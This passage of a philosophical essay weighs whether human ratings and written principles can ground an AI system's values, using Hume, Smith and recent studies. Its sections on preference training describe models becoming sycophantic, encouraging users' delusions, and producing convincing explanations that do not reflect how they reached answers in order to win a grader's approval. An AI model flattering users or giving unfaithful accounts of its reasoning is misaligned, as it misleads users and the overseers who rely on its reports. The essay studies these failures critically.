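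Kim and colleagues would rather start from principles. One is a test of whether I could still achieve my aim if everyone with my reasons acted as I do. Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone did this, shops would lock up their watches, and I couldn't get away with it. Prinz's example of kicking children is a problem for this test too. Kim and colleagues' other principles, about utility and autonomy, would presumably forbid the kicking, but then those principles need a defence too.

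A better reply to them draws on Hume and Smith. Developers can treat people's ratings as evidence of what an informed and impartial spectator would approve of, without claiming that machines should copy what people do or even what they prefer. If Hume or Smith was right, facts about human feelings do bear on what is right, and a rater's ignorance or partiality is an error to correct, just as Hume's employer corrects for her fondness for her servant. This reply still needs the premise that the spectator's approval is the right standard, which no collection of ratings can show and Price would deny. But Price and Kim also need premises that no observation can prove.

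Spizzirri raises the same problem about both ratings and written principles. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim. He may also be following the crowd, misunderstanding the answers or trying to influence the system, and the record looks the same in every case. Spizzirri says that no amount of further behavioural data can resolve this. That seems too strong, because developers could often tell a whim from a conviction by asking again the next week. They still wouldn't know whether the conviction was right, which is all Spizzirri needs. (He also takes Hume to have ruled out every inference from facts to values, which goes further than Hume's text, but his point about ratings doesn't depend on it.)

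Spizzirri considers the reply that developers could assume a moral framework and use the data only to fill in the details. For example, they might assume that everyone's values fit on a single scale, then estimate where each thing falls. He answers that this only moves the gap to the assumption, which is itself a moral commitment. He also thinks the assumption is false, because he agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Written principles don't settle such conflicts either, since a model told to be helpful and harmless still has no guidance for cases where it can't be both.

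Spizzirri thinks specifying values becomes dangerous when developers stop revising the specification while the system keeps changing the world around it. He doesn't conclude that they should stop specifying values. This is sensible, but revision can make principles worse as well as better. Anyone who wants to know whether a revision is an improvement faces Burnet's old problem of finding a further test.

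### Learning to be praised

People's ratings may also reflect something other than what they think is right. Il Foglio's essay *What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026), which compares language models with Smith's impartial spectator, accepts that a system trained on recorded approval "does not learn to be praiseworthy: it learns to be praised".

Suppose Hume's borrower asks a chatbot whether he may keep the miser's money, and rates its answer. He may well prefer an answer that tells him his children come first. If developers train the model on many ratings like his, it will become more likely to tell the next borrower the same thing, whether or not it is good advice. Mandeville's lawgivers also flattered people, but they did so to make them restrain themselves.

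Heylighen similarly says that developers select language models for satisfying their users, and that this makes the models "sycophantic". He cites cases, some of which ended in suicide, in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that answers selected to satisfy users will usually also be good.

The essay in Il Foglio points out that in Smith's theory, too, the desire for praise comes first, and we only gradually learn to judge ourselves without an audience. It suggests that developers move a model towards this kind of self-judgment when they train it to evaluate itself against stated principles instead of only seeking the user's approval. It adds that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written a "constitution" that mostly sets out values to apply in context, because fixed rules can't anticipate every situation.

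Training on principles can change which answers are rewarded. If the principles require honesty even when it is unwelcome, and the grader applies them properly, the answer that flatters the borrower will be rejected. But the training still rewards whatever the grader accepts. Spizzirri describes a system trained to be transparent, which might learn to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. A grader who saw only the explanations would approve of them, and the model would have learned to win the approval of a stricter judge.

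Smith's account of the step from praise to praiseworthiness relies on a person's desire to have the qualities he admires in others. The essay doesn't identify anything in a model that plays this part, and it doesn't measure flattery before and after training on principles. Written principles seem closer to Smith's general rules, with the same risk of preserving other people's mistakes.

### Consulting an artificial spectator

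In *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, Tomczak (2023) proposes using a machine to help us judge ourselves. He starts from three standard criticisms of Smith: the imagined spectator shares the prejudices of its society, we have no clear procedure for consulting it, and we can't tell whether its advice is justified. A machine that had learned from a much wider range of societies than any one person knows might help with the first problem, and might help with the second because we know how to put a question to a machine.

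Tomczak is much less hopeful about the third. Even if a machine could explain its advice, we might be unable to tell whether its judgement or ours was better justified. He also thinks a spectator has to understand emotions, and doubts that the machines of his time could. So he wants people to use the machine as a second opinion when they know their own judgement is unreliable, and to remain responsible for their decisions.

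Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* objects that a machine can't be Smith's spectator, because the spectator's value lies in the effort of imagining one. Someone who asks ChatGPT what to do, instead of imagining what others would think if they saw him, is like a man who sends somebody else to the gym for him. He may get good advice, but he loses the practice that would teach him to judge for himself. The essay's author is happy to let AI explain to his children why the sea is salty, but when one of them asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the author thinks his own fumbling answer does them both more good.

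This is a strong objection to letting a machine decide, but Tomczak proposes a machine that describes, for example, what a burning town looks like to the people who live there, and leaves the citizen to imagine it and decide. Smith could hardly object to that, since he blamed the bad judgement of nations at war partly on the distance of neutral observers.

The more serious problem is that the machine might not be neutral. An Athenian who consulted a model trained on Greek writing would probably have heard that it was all right to abandon an unwanted baby. Tomczak says that a machine which knows nothing outside our society may amplify our errors, and that he hasn't found a clear solution in Smith for feelings perverted by religious or political fanaticism. Butler's sincere persecutor might trust a machine that had learned from his fellow believers even more than he trusts the believers, because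 he would think it was impartial. The Cosmos Institute adds that people find it hard not to defer to a machine that flatters them.

### How models respond to other people's feelings

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested whether emotional words change a model's verdicts, prompted by Haidt's theory that quick feelings drive moral judgement. They took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had GPT-5.1 write two versions of each situation, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion from a list of twelve, without changing the action. "Buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version, and the buyer felt remorse in the other. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

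In a second test, the researchers used 1,008 claims about what a person deserves, in groups of four. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, which is reasonable, or because she cheated on him, which isn't. The researchers added the same pair of emotions to all four claims in a group and counted how often a model then rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

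| Model | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Groups reversed, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

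The changes in rating come from the first test and the reversals from the second. Numbers such as 8B are model sizes in billions of adjustable parameters. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the smaller model's ratings usually changed more. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be even steadier.

Some of these shifts may be reasonable, though Saim and Jiang regard them as a weakness. The feeling here belongs to the person who acted, whereas in the disgust experiments it belonged to the person judging and was unrelated to the case. Hutcheson thought we judge people by their motives, and a man who cuts off his foster parents with joy does seem worse than one who does it with remorse. Remorse raised the models' ratings and relief tended to lower them, which looks more like a judgement of character than a simple reaction to pleasant and unpleasant words.

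The reversals are harder to defend. Feeling proud doesn't make it more reasonable to expect dinner for cheating than for an anniversary.

The researchers also had four people rate 100 of the forum situations. The raters' scores rose slightly with both positive (+0.20) and negative (+0.25) emotions, and the paper concludes that humans don't share the models' pattern. Four people are too few to show this, especially since one of them did share the pattern.

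### Whether machines have passions

This experiment tests how models respond to words about feelings. It can't show whether a model has any feelings, and the comparison with Hume and Smith may not hold on this point.

Heylighen thinks that language models have no feelings. In his view, feeling something means experiencing it as good or bad for one's own life, and a model has no life to maintain. A prompt can't harm a model the way a lack of water kills an animal. If a model writes that a question has upset it, the only trace of the upset is in that conversation's text. He allows that models have "acquired preferences" for some answers over others. He also reports that a growing number of people disagree with him about feelings, including the biologist Richard Dawkins, who seems to have become convinced that his chatbot is conscious. Il Foglio agrees with Heylighen and says that models have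 "the judge without the court", meaning that they can identify what deserves blame but suffer no consequences when they deserve it themselves.

Hume's account of the passions is easier to apply to machines than Smith's account of sympathy. Hume thought that we often recognize calm passions only by their effects on what we do. If anything that steadily inclines a system towards some outcomes counts as a passion, then a model's acquired preferences might count, and Hume's claim that reason needs help from a passion could be true of machines. Smith's spectator, however, can shudder at the rack because she knows what pain is like. A model that has never been in pain may predict exactly what she would say, but whether it could approve or disapprove of anything in Smith's sense depends on whether it feels anything when it judges.

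Railton would reply that we may not need machines to feel if they reliably notice what matters and give it weight. That may be enough for someone who only wants good advice about a debt. Hutcheson would still deny that the machine was virtuous, because he thought virtue requires caring about other people.
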